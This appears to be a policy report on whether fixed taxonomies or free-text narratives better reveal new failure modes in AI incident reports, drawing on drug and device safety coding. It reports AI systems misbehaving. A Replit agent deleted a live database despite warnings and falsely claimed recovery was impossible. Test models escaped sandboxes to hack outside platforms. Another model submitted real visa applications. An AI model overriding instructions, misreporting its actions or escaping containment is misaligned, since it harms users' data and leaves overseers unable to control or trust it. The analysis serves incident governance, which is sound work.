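# Fixed categories and free-text accounts in AI incident reports: which reveals new failure modes?

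## How incidents are recorded, and what makes a failure mode new

An AI incident report records an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Companies, regulators and public archives collect these reports to learn from failures. A report can include a narrative, which describes what happened in free text, and codes, which are labels chosen from a fixed list so that others can find and count similar cases. The whole list, with its definitions and hierarchy, is a taxonomy. Whoever writes a taxonomy has to guess in advance how things will go wrong, so fixed lists may hide failures that nobody guessed, and free text may reveal them.

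In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software from plain-language descriptions. The agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when nothing should change. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr's site, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. The agent afterwards wrote, falsely, that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin restored the data with the platform's rollback function, as The Register reported in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The German news site heise, in *Artificial intelligence*, adds that Replit used one database for preview, testing and live operation, that the app was a demo, and that Lemkin lost about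 100 hours of work.

### One event, three codes

Three organisations have labelled this incident, each differently. In the AI Incident Database, a program gave the record, *Incident 1152*, the code 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", from an MIT AI Risk Repository taxonomy. The code is defensible because its definition covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions. But the database's *MIT* page shows 253 incidents under 7.3, about a quarter of the 988 it counts, and the code alone doesn't distinguish an agent that overrode a freeze from any other system that worked badly. A coder who focused on the false statement about recovery might have chosen 3.1, "False or misleading information", and one who focused on the ignored warnings might have chosen 7.1, which covers AI systems that act against their users' goals.

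OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, uses the same event as its example of "Rogue Agents". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) defines that category by misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The label covers the concealment, which 7.3 omits, but not Replit's part in the incident. The agent could reach live data because Replit's platform did not separate live data from test data. A reader with only the code would look for the fault in the model, whereas the company's main repair was to split the databases.

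The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an automated monitor of AI news. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) has the harm codes "Economic/Property" and "Reputational". Both codes describe the damage fairly, but neither explains how it happened. The machine-written explanation beside them also refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data.

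One remedy is to attach several codes to each incident. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents, where the records within the scope of OWASP's list carry 2.14 of its codes on average. They also grade how independently each agent acted. They grade Replit's agent "semi-autonomous" because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that the user had delegated. Combining codes this way loses less information, but no combination of the labels above would let a reader work out that the warnings came before the deletion, or that the false statement about recovery nearly stopped Lemkin from trying it. Information that is in the narrative but can't be recovered from the codes is called coding loss.

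### Four systems

AI incident databases are young, and drug and device regulators have a much longer record of working with codes and narratives together.

MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, is the international dictionary for coding suspected side effects of medicines. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), who work for the organisation that maintains it, describe its five levels in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*. From most specific to most general, these are lowest level terms, preferred terms, high level terms, high level group terms and 27 system organ classes. For instance, "Coronavirus infections" is a high level term in the class "Infections and infestations". A term can belong to more than one organ class, so analysts can reach the same reports by different routes.

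The IMDRF codes, from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, do the equivalent job for medical devices. They come in seven lists, or annexes, and the FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* sets out what each is for:

| Annex | What its codes describe |
|---|---|
| A | The problem with the device |
| B | The type of investigation |
| C | What the investigation found |
| D | The conclusion about the root cause |
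| E | The affected person's signs, symptoms or conditions |
| F | The consequences for that person's health |
| G | The component involved |

Each annex is a tree of codes, from generic to specific. Reporters should choose the most specific code that fits, and may choose several from the same annex. The FDA, the US regulator, has matched each of its own device codes to a single IMDRF code.

MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device reports, contains the last ten years of reports, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The agency receives several hundred thousand reports a year. Its *Device Adverse Event Overview* warns that these may be incomplete, late, unverified or biased, and that they can't be used to determine how common an event is.

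The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that groups news stories and other reports about the same event into one incident. Incident 1152, for example, has five reports. The database hosts several taxonomies, and according to its *List of taxonomies*, the outside contributors remain responsible for them.

### From the event to a revised list

A report goes through much the same stages in all of these fields, but the people who act at each stage differ.

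Before an incident can be recorded, a person or a software monitor has to notice it. Monitors catch many incidents, but not all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a survey of the field (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026), cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Rules on who must report vary by field. Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use medical devices must report incidents to the FDA, while health professionals, patients and consumers may choose to. For AI, laws in the European Union, California and New York define which serious incidents companies must report, but anyone can submit an event to AIID.

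A regulator or database operator designs the form and its questions before the reporter fills it in and writes the narrative. On AIID, where the sources are often news articles, each record pairs the sources with a short description of the whole incident.

The next step is coding, where the fields differ most. A device manufacturer that files a report picks the codes for its own product. In Australia the medicines regulator, the TGA, codes the reports it receives with MedDRA before they enter its public database. AIID's MIT codes come from an automated process set up by the researcher Simon Mylius. These arrangements presumably fail in different ways, since a manufacturer knows the device well but has an interest in how its failure looks, while a program has only the text. Choosing codes is also hard for people who do it in good faith. In February 2026 the IMDRF (2026) published a guide with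 general principles and worked examples for common coding problems, along with four online quizzes.

Analysts then count the codes. A raw count depends heavily on how many people use a product, so they often use disproportionality analysis, a statistical check of whether a code appears more often with one product than with all others. They can also search, classify or group the narratives by computer, which is called narrative mining. Either method may produce a signal, which is a pattern in reports that suggests a previously unknown problem and calls for investigation. A signal does not prove a cause, so safety experts at the regulator or the manufacturer must review the individual reports, including the narratives, and judge whether the product is likely to have caused the problem.

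If the taxonomy has no code for a real problem, someone has to request one. The FDA no longer adds device codes at manufacturers' request and directs manufacturers to the IMDRF instead. In a March 2026 update, the IMDRF (2026) working group reported that it had accepted 128 of 380 change requests. Reports already in the database keep their old codes unless someone recodes them by going back to the narratives and assigning codes from the newer list.

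Incidents can be counted only under codes that already exist, so when a failure has no code, someone has to notice it in some other way before anyone can propose a code for it.

### When a failure counts as new

In this report, a new failure mode is a way of failing that no specific code in the current taxonomy describes. Almost any event can get some code, because a tree of codes has generic branches near the root and many lists also have a residual code, such as "other" or "appropriate term not available". A database with no uncoded reports may therefore still contain many new failures.

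Newness in this sense is easy to confuse with two other situations. One is a known failure in a new setting. In the same month as the Replit deletion, Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands, and AIID's editors link the two incidents. The incidents involved different companies and products, and the errors apparently arose in different ways. But if a taxonomy already has a code for agents that destroy their users' data, the Gemini case belongs under it and the taxonomy needs no change. The report may still be important, since it suggests that the problem is not limited to one vendor.

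The other is a known failure that a coder has put in the wrong category. Suppose a taxonomy had separate codes for recoverable and permanent data loss. A coder who relied on the OECD monitor's explanation would choose "permanent" for the Replit incident, and the count of recoverable losses would be one too low. The remedy here is to correct the record. Miscoding can keep a known failure out of the counts as completely as a missing code would, so a failure's absence from them does not show that the taxonomy lacks a code for it.

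COVID-19 is the clearest example of a missing code, although it is a disease and not a malfunction. The version of MedDRA released on 1 March 2020 had no terms for it, so coders had to choose a broader term or a different one. Better training would not have helped them, because the list itself had to change. O'Hare and colleagues recount how the maintainers added 68 new terms in a special release in April.

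Whether the Replit failure is new depends on which list it is compared with. The MIT taxonomy, as AIID applies it, has no code for an agent that carries out a destructive command against explicit instructions. Code 7.1 comes close, but it also covers reward hacking, power-seeking and much else, so the failure is arguably new there. It is not new by OWASP's list, which appeared in December 2025, five months after the deletion. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present that list's entries as a response to incidents of this kind. To a database engineer, part of the failure is an old mistake, because keeping test data and live data apart was standard advice long before AI agents. This definition of newness gives three answers for one event, but people can check each answer by comparing the narrative with the list to see whether any specific code fits. They will sometimes disagree about how specific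 a code has to be.

### The case for each

The argument for codes is that nobody can compare several hundred thousand reports a year if each reporter uses different words for the same thing. O'Hare and colleagues say standard terms let regulators pool data across countries and detect signals early. They maintain the dictionary of these terms, so they have reason to favor it, but the point about pooling is hard to dispute. The latest IMDRF update maps the upper levels of Annex A to MedDRA, which should make it easier to look at drug and device reports together.

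A fixed category applied to every record can also expose a gap in testing that readers of individual accounts would probably miss. Kumar and colleagues labelled each event in their catalogue by how it came to light, with a separate class for failures that no attacker had triggered. They found 92 of these, 87 of which had done real harm. They also found that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test set for AI agents, begin with an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could therefore pass the whole set without facing the situation in which Replit's agent failed.

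Categories have to be chosen before an event happens, so someone describing it afterwards can mention things that no one thought to ask about, such as a database shared between testing and live use. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue was built for AI agents and finished only in September 2026, but it still classes the starting point of 113 events, nearly a quarter of the total, as "other". The catalogue keeps the original wording next to the category, so a later reader can still see what those starting points were.

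Sidhu and colleagues treat the balance between fixed categories and free text as unsolved, listing it as an open problem both for designing report forms and for analysing whole datasets. As an example rather than a measurement, they say that a taxonomy of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". This applies to lists that sort incidents by technology. A list of harms should last longer, since people lost money and property before transformers too. But, like the OECD's codes for Replit, it describes the damage and not the mechanism.

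Revising the list more often is not a full solution either, because continual revision breaks comparability over time, according to the same survey. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now lists 24 subdomains in its taxonomy, while AIID's record of the Replit incident still refers to 23. Anyone who counts incidents across both versions has to find out what changed before trusting a trend.

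Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that free text has a weakness too, since open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports. The Replit narrative is unusually detailed because Lemkin posted about the episode for days, with screenshots, and several news outlets followed up. An analyst might have learned no more from a two-line complaint about the same deletion than from the code.

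## What report forms ask, and how their lists shape the answers

A fixed list affects a report before any coder sees it, because the person filling in the form reads the options before answering, and the options suggest what sort of answer the designers had in mind. Survey researchers have studied this effect for decades. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman (1982) reviewed how the wording, form and placement of questions change the answers, and they covered both open and closed questions.

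### One question, with and without a list

In a later experiment, reported in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked a national sample of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Half of them, chosen at random, answered in their own words. The other half heard a list of four problems: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. Schuman and Scott deliberately chose problems that people rarely volunteered, and told respondents who heard the list that they could name a different one.

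About 2% of respondents who were asked the open question named any of the four, compared with 60% of those given the list. The share who named public schools rose from about 1% to 32%. Both groups were free to give any answer, but most people who heard the list chose from it.

An incident form with an "other" box gives its users the same freedom, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that they will always use it when they should. The parallel is loose, because people may form an opinion about national problems on the spot, whereas someone reporting an incident has a real event in mind. A person who has lost a database won't report a privacy breach just because the form lists one. A list is more likely to distort the report when an event has several aspects, as the Replit deletion did. If a form had offered "data loss" and "false information", the reporter would probably have chosen one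 or both and not mentioned that testing and live use shared a database.

Schuman and Scott also found a problem with open questions. They asked people for the most important national or world event or change of the previous half-century. About 1% mentioned the invention of the computer when answering in their own words, but about 30% chose it when it was on a list. Presumably many respondents didn't think of an invention as an event until they saw one on the list. A reporter could likewise leave out a shared database because they didn't realize it counted as an answer, not because they thought it was unimportant.

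Some evidence favors open questions. In the experiment reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, open answers reflected the concerns that mattered to respondents. According to the paper, closed questions dominate interviews mainly because open answers are harder and more expensive to code.

### What checklists find

Medical researchers face a problem closer to incident reporting, since they need patients to tell them about harms. Lists draw many more reports from patients than open questions do. Bent, Padula and Avins (2006) tested this in *Better ways to question patients about adverse medical events*, a randomised trial with just over 200 men who were taking a placebo before a trial of a prostate treatment. Each man received an open question, an open question with a definition of what to report, or a checklist of common side effects. Of the men given the checklist,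 77% reported at least one problem, compared with 14% and 13% for the two open questions.

The men were all taking a placebo, so no active drug had caused these problems, and the checklist evidently collected many everyday complaints. This is tolerable in a drug trial because researchers can ask the placebo and treated groups the same questions and compare the answers. An AI incident database has no placebo group, so if adding a checklist doubled the number of reports, an analyst could not easily tell how many of the extra reports had anything to do with AI.

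Allen and colleagues (2018) reviewed 33 studies comparing ways of asking trial participants about harms in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*, a systematic review published by Cochrane. They concluded that general questions may miss effects that more thorough questioning would find, including some that may matter to patients or doctors. The studies were too varied, and often too weak, to establish whether the methods find different kinds of effects, which is the more important question for new failure modes.

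*How experiences become data* offers some evidence from two trials of interactions between malaria and HIV drugs. A checklist brought up problems that a general question had missed, and long interviews afterwards brought up problems that the checklist had missed. The researchers doubt that any checklist could be complete enough to prompt everything that participants had forgotten or dismissed as irrelevant. But the extra reports made little practical difference in these two trials. They did not change who was eligible to take part or which events staff attributed to the drugs, although the researchers add that lost events could matter in data pooled from many trials.

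The choice of items on the list also matters. In a survey of former hospital patients, researchers first asked about four areas of care: medicines the patient already took, new medicines, surgery and tests. They then went through 11 symptoms and conditions, and finally asked whether the patient had gone back to a hospital because of complications. The first set of questions identified 540 adverse events. According to *Four Care Domains Associated with Adverse Events*, the later questions identified another 305. They added 151 surgical events, 49 of them nerve damage, to the original 141. A further 80 events did not belong to any of the four areas.

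The first list covers causes and the second mostly covers effects. A patient who doesn't connect a numb hand with an operation may say no to a question about surgery but yes to one about nerves. AI forms could similarly put questions about what happened to the affected person or system before questions about what the AI did wrong. The survey can't show how much of the gain came from the change of list, because being asked a second time also gives people another chance to remember.

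More prompting could also have produced more false reports. According to *Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events*, physicians who checked the patients' answers confirmed 88% of the reports from the first list and 87% of those from the symptom list as separate adverse events. They confirmed only 5 of the 54 reports from the final question, which asked about going back to hospital, and rejected the others because there was too little evidence or an underlying disease was to blame. But that question came last, after the two lists had picked up most of the real events, so its low confirmation rate is weak evidence about broad questions in general.

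Specialists in malaria trials favour combining general and structured questions. In *Working towards consensus on methods used to elicit participant-reported safety data*, an expert panel agreed that the best general question asks whether participants have noticed any change or new complaint since the last visit. The panel advised against asking about side effects "from the drug", which requires participants to judge the cause. It also endorsed 39 of 44 questions about specific signs and symptoms. Of the 39 malaria trials surveyed in *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, 12 combined general and structured questions, 10 used only structured ones and 7 used only general ones. This variation makes results hard to compare, which is the main argument for structured questions. A 2026 review of research on electrical nerve stimulation, in *Development and feasibility testing of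 the taVNS adverse events questionnaire*, found that studies with structured questionnaires had the most detailed and comparable data.

### Boxes and prose on AI forms

Official AI reporting schemes also combine the two, in different proportions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers companies that train the largest AI models. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to ask for four things:

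| Item | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| The date of the incident | Box |
| Whether it was associated with internal use of a model | Box |
| Why it qualifies as a critical safety incident | Reasons that refer to the law's own list |
| What happened | A "short and plain statement" in prose |

The law lets Cal OES decide how to lay out the report form, and the office now takes reports through a secure online portal. In *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES invites both developers and members of the public to use the portal.

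A developer may have to fill in the prose field before it knows what caused the incident. It must file within 15 days of discovering the incident, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may amend the report later but does not have to. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws also don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep. The state may therefore receive only a thin first account.

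Few people will read the full incident reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain their contents through a public records request, and that companies' trade secrets may be redacted from the reports before legislators see them. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. Outside researchers will therefore get something close to counts, and officials will have to notice any narrative that describes a failure no category covers.

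In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show compliance, sets out what such a report should contain. Dates and the model's name fit in boxes, but most of the rest needs sentences: the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and what the company has done in response. The report should also include patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as near misses. The "chain of events" field is particularly useful for revealing new failures, because the company has to describe a sequence without being given a list of possible steps. In the Replit case, that description would have included the warnings that came before the deletion. For high-risk systems, a separate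 category in the Act that includes AI used in hiring, the European Commission published a draft reporting template in September 2025.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) relies more on fixed categories. Adopting the framework is voluntary, but seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory for those who do. The criteria cover the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and its task. Reporters can answer many of them, such as the type and severity of harm, with a choice or a few words. The description of the incident is the main place for anything the other criteria don't cover.

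Dixon and Frase (2025) propose a shorter set in *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The components, which have no legal force, include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context and circumstances. A fixed list suits the type of incident and the severity of harm, but context and circumstances need prose and would lose most of their value in a drop-down menu.

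### The definition as a list

California's form asks developers why an incident qualifies. A developer that decides an incident doesn't qualify has no duty to file, so the state may never receive a description of it. The definition of a critical safety incident therefore works as a fixed list with no residual code. SB 53 has four kinds, and each leaves out failures that are quite similar to the ones it covers:

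| What SB 53 covers | A similar failure outside it |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | Someone steals the weights and nobody is hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack by an unsupervised model does $200 million of damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | A model escapes a test and breaks into another company |
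| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | A model deceives a customer |

(Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.) The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, but the deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

The second kind depends on another list. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Suppose an agent misread an ordinary instruction and wiped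 the records of thousands of businesses, at a cost of $2 billion. If nobody was hurt, and the agent had not attacked anyone or evaded anyone's control, then on a literal reading the developer would not have to report it.

The law also defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" one. A strict reading would exclude failures that nobody foresaw. A court might well read the word more broadly, since lawyers often ask only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone predicted the mechanism. But a company decides whether to report long before any court rules, and it can cite the wording as a reason not to.

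Definitions based on outcomes have an advantage over lists of mechanisms. If a model causes a death after its developer loses control of it, SB 53 requires a report however strange the model's behaviour was. But such a definition misses the same behaviour when it does little damage, which is when a report would be most useful because there is still time to prevent something worse.

### Incidents that fell outside

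In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment), reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the incident triggered no disclosure rule in California and that OpenAI itself disclosed it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold.

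The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Yet Fischer and Presta conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no such breakout has clearly met the definition in SB 53. According to the research organisation GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

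Voluntary disclosure can be slow. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

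*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a stranger case, which came to light in October. A model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's live site and used the real form. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

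None of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 fits this case. Nobody was injured, the damage was negligible, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. Legislators would probably not have anticipated it. The mechanism can be explained in a sentence or two. A test page was unavailable, and the model treated the real one as a substitute. This could recur where it would do more harm, such as in a payment system. Officials know about it because Anthropic chose to tell them.

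### Changing the list

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department's *transparency in frontier ai act* page has a form for collecting input. The review covers these definitions, which determine who must report, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what they must report. That definition will stay the same unless legislators take it up separately.

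Incident reporting may soon expand. The governor recommended this in November 2026, and OpenAI had already asked in August for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI's proposed definition covers behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face hack but probably not the visa applications, because the model used a form on a live website and, as far as anyone has said, did not get past any security controls.

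GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The effect depends on how legislators define a near miss. If the definition covered only narrowly avoided catastrophes, twenty incomplete visa applications would still be left out, because they did not come close to causing any deaths.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different list from California's. According to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025), that version counted a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, as a safety incident if the behaviour gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face hack might well have qualified. The version that takes effect at the start of 2027 uses essentially California's definition, according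 to Fischer and Presta, as does Illinois's SB 315. Both laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but that doesn't help with incidents the definition excludes, and those exclusions are now essentially the same in three states.

The EU's definition is a list of harms: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Commentators disagree on whether it covers the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the incident but that future ones may fall outside the rule. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that OpenAI had to report it, as do Fischer and Presta, who note that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. OpenAI did file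 a report, but the EU's AI Office judged it insufficient and opened an investigation.

These laws all focus on a few large developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that AI agents and models that anyone can download also urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that downloadable models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require reports about models below its computing power threshold. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services may choose whether to review their reports, while it must review those from frontier developers.

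The White House has been less specific. After the visa applications became public, its Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process. A demand this broad could bring in reports of failures that no state's list anticipates. It also leaves each company to decide what counts as an incident, and companies that define the term differently will send reports that officials can't easily compare.

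## What is lost when a narrative is turned into codes

Once a report arrives, someone has to choose codes for its narrative. Information can drop out at this step in at least five ways, and a report on the Replit deletion could have suffered from any of them:

| What goes wrong | How it might look for the Replit deletion |
|---|---|
| No suitable term exists | The list has no code for an agent that destroys data against instructions |
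| The coder substitutes a near term | The list has that code, but the coder picks the broader "software malfunction" |
| The coder omits part of the account | The codes cover the deletion but not the false statement about recovery |
| One event is split over several terms | Three codes record lost data, an ignored instruction and a false statement, but not how they are connected |
| The reporter picks a category that avoids scrutiny | The company files the event as a service outage, which nobody investigates |

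Of the five problems, only a missing term requires a longer list, but any of them can hide a failure from someone who reads only the codes.

### How often coders disagree

In drug safety, how often a term is missing depends heavily on the dictionary. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012), a systematic review, describes a 1997 study that coded the events from one drug trial twice, using two dictionaries. With MedDRA, 90% of the matches between the original description and the code were exact or acceptable, compared with only 62% with COSTART, an older dictionary. The list of the ten most common side effects also differed substantially between the two.

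MedDRA has grown since then to more than 78,000 terms at its lowest level. The MIT taxonomy that AIID applies has about two dozen subdomains, so people who code AI incidents will probably fail to find a suitable term far more often than people who code side effects. But a long list makes it harder to choose between terms. According to Schroll and colleagues, a coder could record insomnia under 11 different preferred terms.

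The reviewers also asked whether two coders who read the same description would pick the same code. Only one of the 520 papers their search returned had tested this. In that study, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events and chose different preferred terms for 12% of them. The difference fell to about 5% at a higher level of the hierarchy, so many of the disagreements were between related terms. A medical committee then checked the codes and judged 8% inaccurate even though the coders had found those events easy, so agreement between two coders does not guarantee that either is right.

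A more recent study found much less agreement, mainly because it used harder material. Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®*, took 11 descriptions from Norway's registry of suspected side effects and gave them to 26 coders, about four fifths of everyone who does this work in the country's public sector. The researchers had agreed on a reference set of preferred terms for each description, with advice from a MedDRA trainer. They compared it with the coders' 286 answers:

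| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 36% |
| Left out a reference term and used a different one | 30% |
| Left out at least one term without replacing it | 18% |
| Added an unnecessary term | 6% |

Most of the remaining answers presumably contained more than one substitution.

The researchers picked descriptions for their ambiguity, so the 36% is not a general accuracy rate. On one easy item, about itching on the palms, soles and chest, all 26 coders gave the reference answer. Garmann and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison of more than 3,000 codes in which patient groups and regulators diverged less than 3% of the time. But they also cite a 2023 study of 1,500 descriptions of medication errors with COVID-19 vaccines, in which about half the descriptions had codes that were unspecific or split one event between several terms.

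The clarity of the original description probably explains much of this range. AI incident reports may well be among the harder ones to code, because the people writing them don't yet have a settled vocabulary like the one doctors use.

### A fall, a faint and a bleed

One Norwegian description is of a patient who came to hospital after a fall or a faint and had a brain bleed. The reporter added, "Not sure if there was head trauma."

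The reference answer has four terms: syncope (fainting), fall, cerebral haemorrhage and head injury. Only 2 of the 26 coders gave all four. Another 23 left out at least one term without replacing it. The other coder substituted "traumatic intracranial haemorrhage", which implies that the injury is established.

The doubtful head injury matters because it bears on the order of events. If the patient hit their head when they fell, the fall may have caused the bleed. Otherwise, the bleed may have come first and caused the fall, and a drug could have caused the bleed. The narrative leaves both possibilities open. The codes have no way to express the reporter's doubt, so even a careful coder has to either record the head injury as a fact or leave it out.

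Eight of the coders later discussed their choices in small groups, and their reasons differed. One was sure that uncertain information should stay out of the codes. Others argued that nearly everything they receive is uncertain, so they should code all of it and correct it later if necessary. Some would have included the head injury if the suspected drug was known to cause dizziness and falls, but not if it was a drug that prevents blood clots. A coder in another group objected that the suspected drug should make no difference.

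MedDRA's training material supports the objection by separating coding from judging causes. But in Norway the same person often does both jobs. This could especially hinder the discovery of anything new, because a coder who keeps only the details that fit a product's known effects will drop the ones that don't. The equivalent for AI would be a coder who knows that a chatbot often makes things up, and so codes the false statement in a report but skips an unfamiliar detail about how the system got access to a file.

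The coders mostly agreed with one another about this patient, so a test of agreement alone would not have revealed the omission. In another item, the coders were probably right and the reference wrong. The description referred to worsening "low metabolism", and the reference was the literal translation, "hypometabolism". Twenty coders chose "hypothyroidism", because the Norwegian phrase is the everyday name for an underactive thyroid. Garmann and colleagues accept that the coders were likely closer to what the reporter meant. None of the 26 answers to that item counted as a match, so the 36% somewhat understates how well the coders did.

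Coders can't always tell which reports need checking. They rated a description of swelling around the eyes, on the cheeks and in the hands as one of the easiest, yet no more than three of them chose the same set of terms. Some wrote "swelling", some wrote "oedema", and one used both because the description was ambiguous. In the earlier study of two coders, by contrast, mistakes were more common in events the coders had rated difficult. A program that sends only reports rated difficult to a second coder would catch some errors but miss others.

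Many of these losses are recoverable. The Norwegian coders made 152 substitutions, and in 66% of them the chosen term belonged to the same high level term as the reference. Another 24% were in the same organ class, and about 11% were in a different one. For example, ten coders recorded "hypotension", or low blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure had dropped seriously after the start of anaesthesia. The reference term was "procedural hypotension". An analyst who searched at the broader level would find both, but couldn't tell from "hypotension" alone that anaesthesia was involved. Garmann and colleagues make a similar point about pain in the upper and lower abdomen, which share a high level term but can be symptoms of very different conditions. Scattering similar events over several terms also weakens the statistics that analysts run on the codes.

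Garmann and colleagues recommend better training and clear rules within each organisation on how to treat ambiguous information. An organisation would have to decide whether it would rather miss some events or record some that never happened. Such rules should make the codes more consistent, but the reporter's uncertainty would still appear only in the narrative. The coders seem to know this, since they said they commonly use the free-text field for information they can't fit into MedDRA.

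### Losses that follow the rules

Coders lose some information by following their instructions correctly. Under the MedDRA coding guide that Schroll and colleagues examined, an intentional overdose was to be coded as "overdose", not as a suicide attempt. A report that a patient had cut her own wrist was to be coded as "self inflicted laceration" unless the text clearly gave suicide as the purpose.

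The rule is sensible, because coders shouldn't guess what a patient intended, just as they shouldn't make a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. But Schroll and colleagues point out that it also makes suicide attempts much harder to find in drug trials. The guide loses detail about infections too. It recommended coding a chlamydial infection of the lungs as "chlamydial infection", the same code used for an infection of the genitals. Because coders lose this information by following the guide, training them to follow it more consistently would increase the loss.

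Other events never reach a coder. Drug trials normally count a symptom only if it is new or has got worse since treatment began. This rule is hard to apply when a patient reports headaches of varying severity at several visits before the first dose. One study in the review found 26 ways of applying the rule, which produced between two and seven adverse events from the same test data.

Even a precise code doesn't help if people don't use it. *Children and Young People Presenting in a Pediatric Emergency Department*, a study from north-west England, looked at young patients who came to hospital in a suicidal crisis. Suicidal thoughts were the main problem for all of them, but clinicians recorded the visits under eight different codes, most often "social problems". They used the specific code for suicidal thoughts only 10% of the time, so anyone relying on that code would have missed about nine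 in ten of these patients.

### The antidepressant trials

An unusually thorough comparison of codes and narratives also concerns suicidal behaviour. In 2003, regulators in the United States and Britain became concerned that antidepressants might cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour in children and adolescents. The drug companies' trials were less help in settling the question than they should have been, because they had labelled events unreliably.

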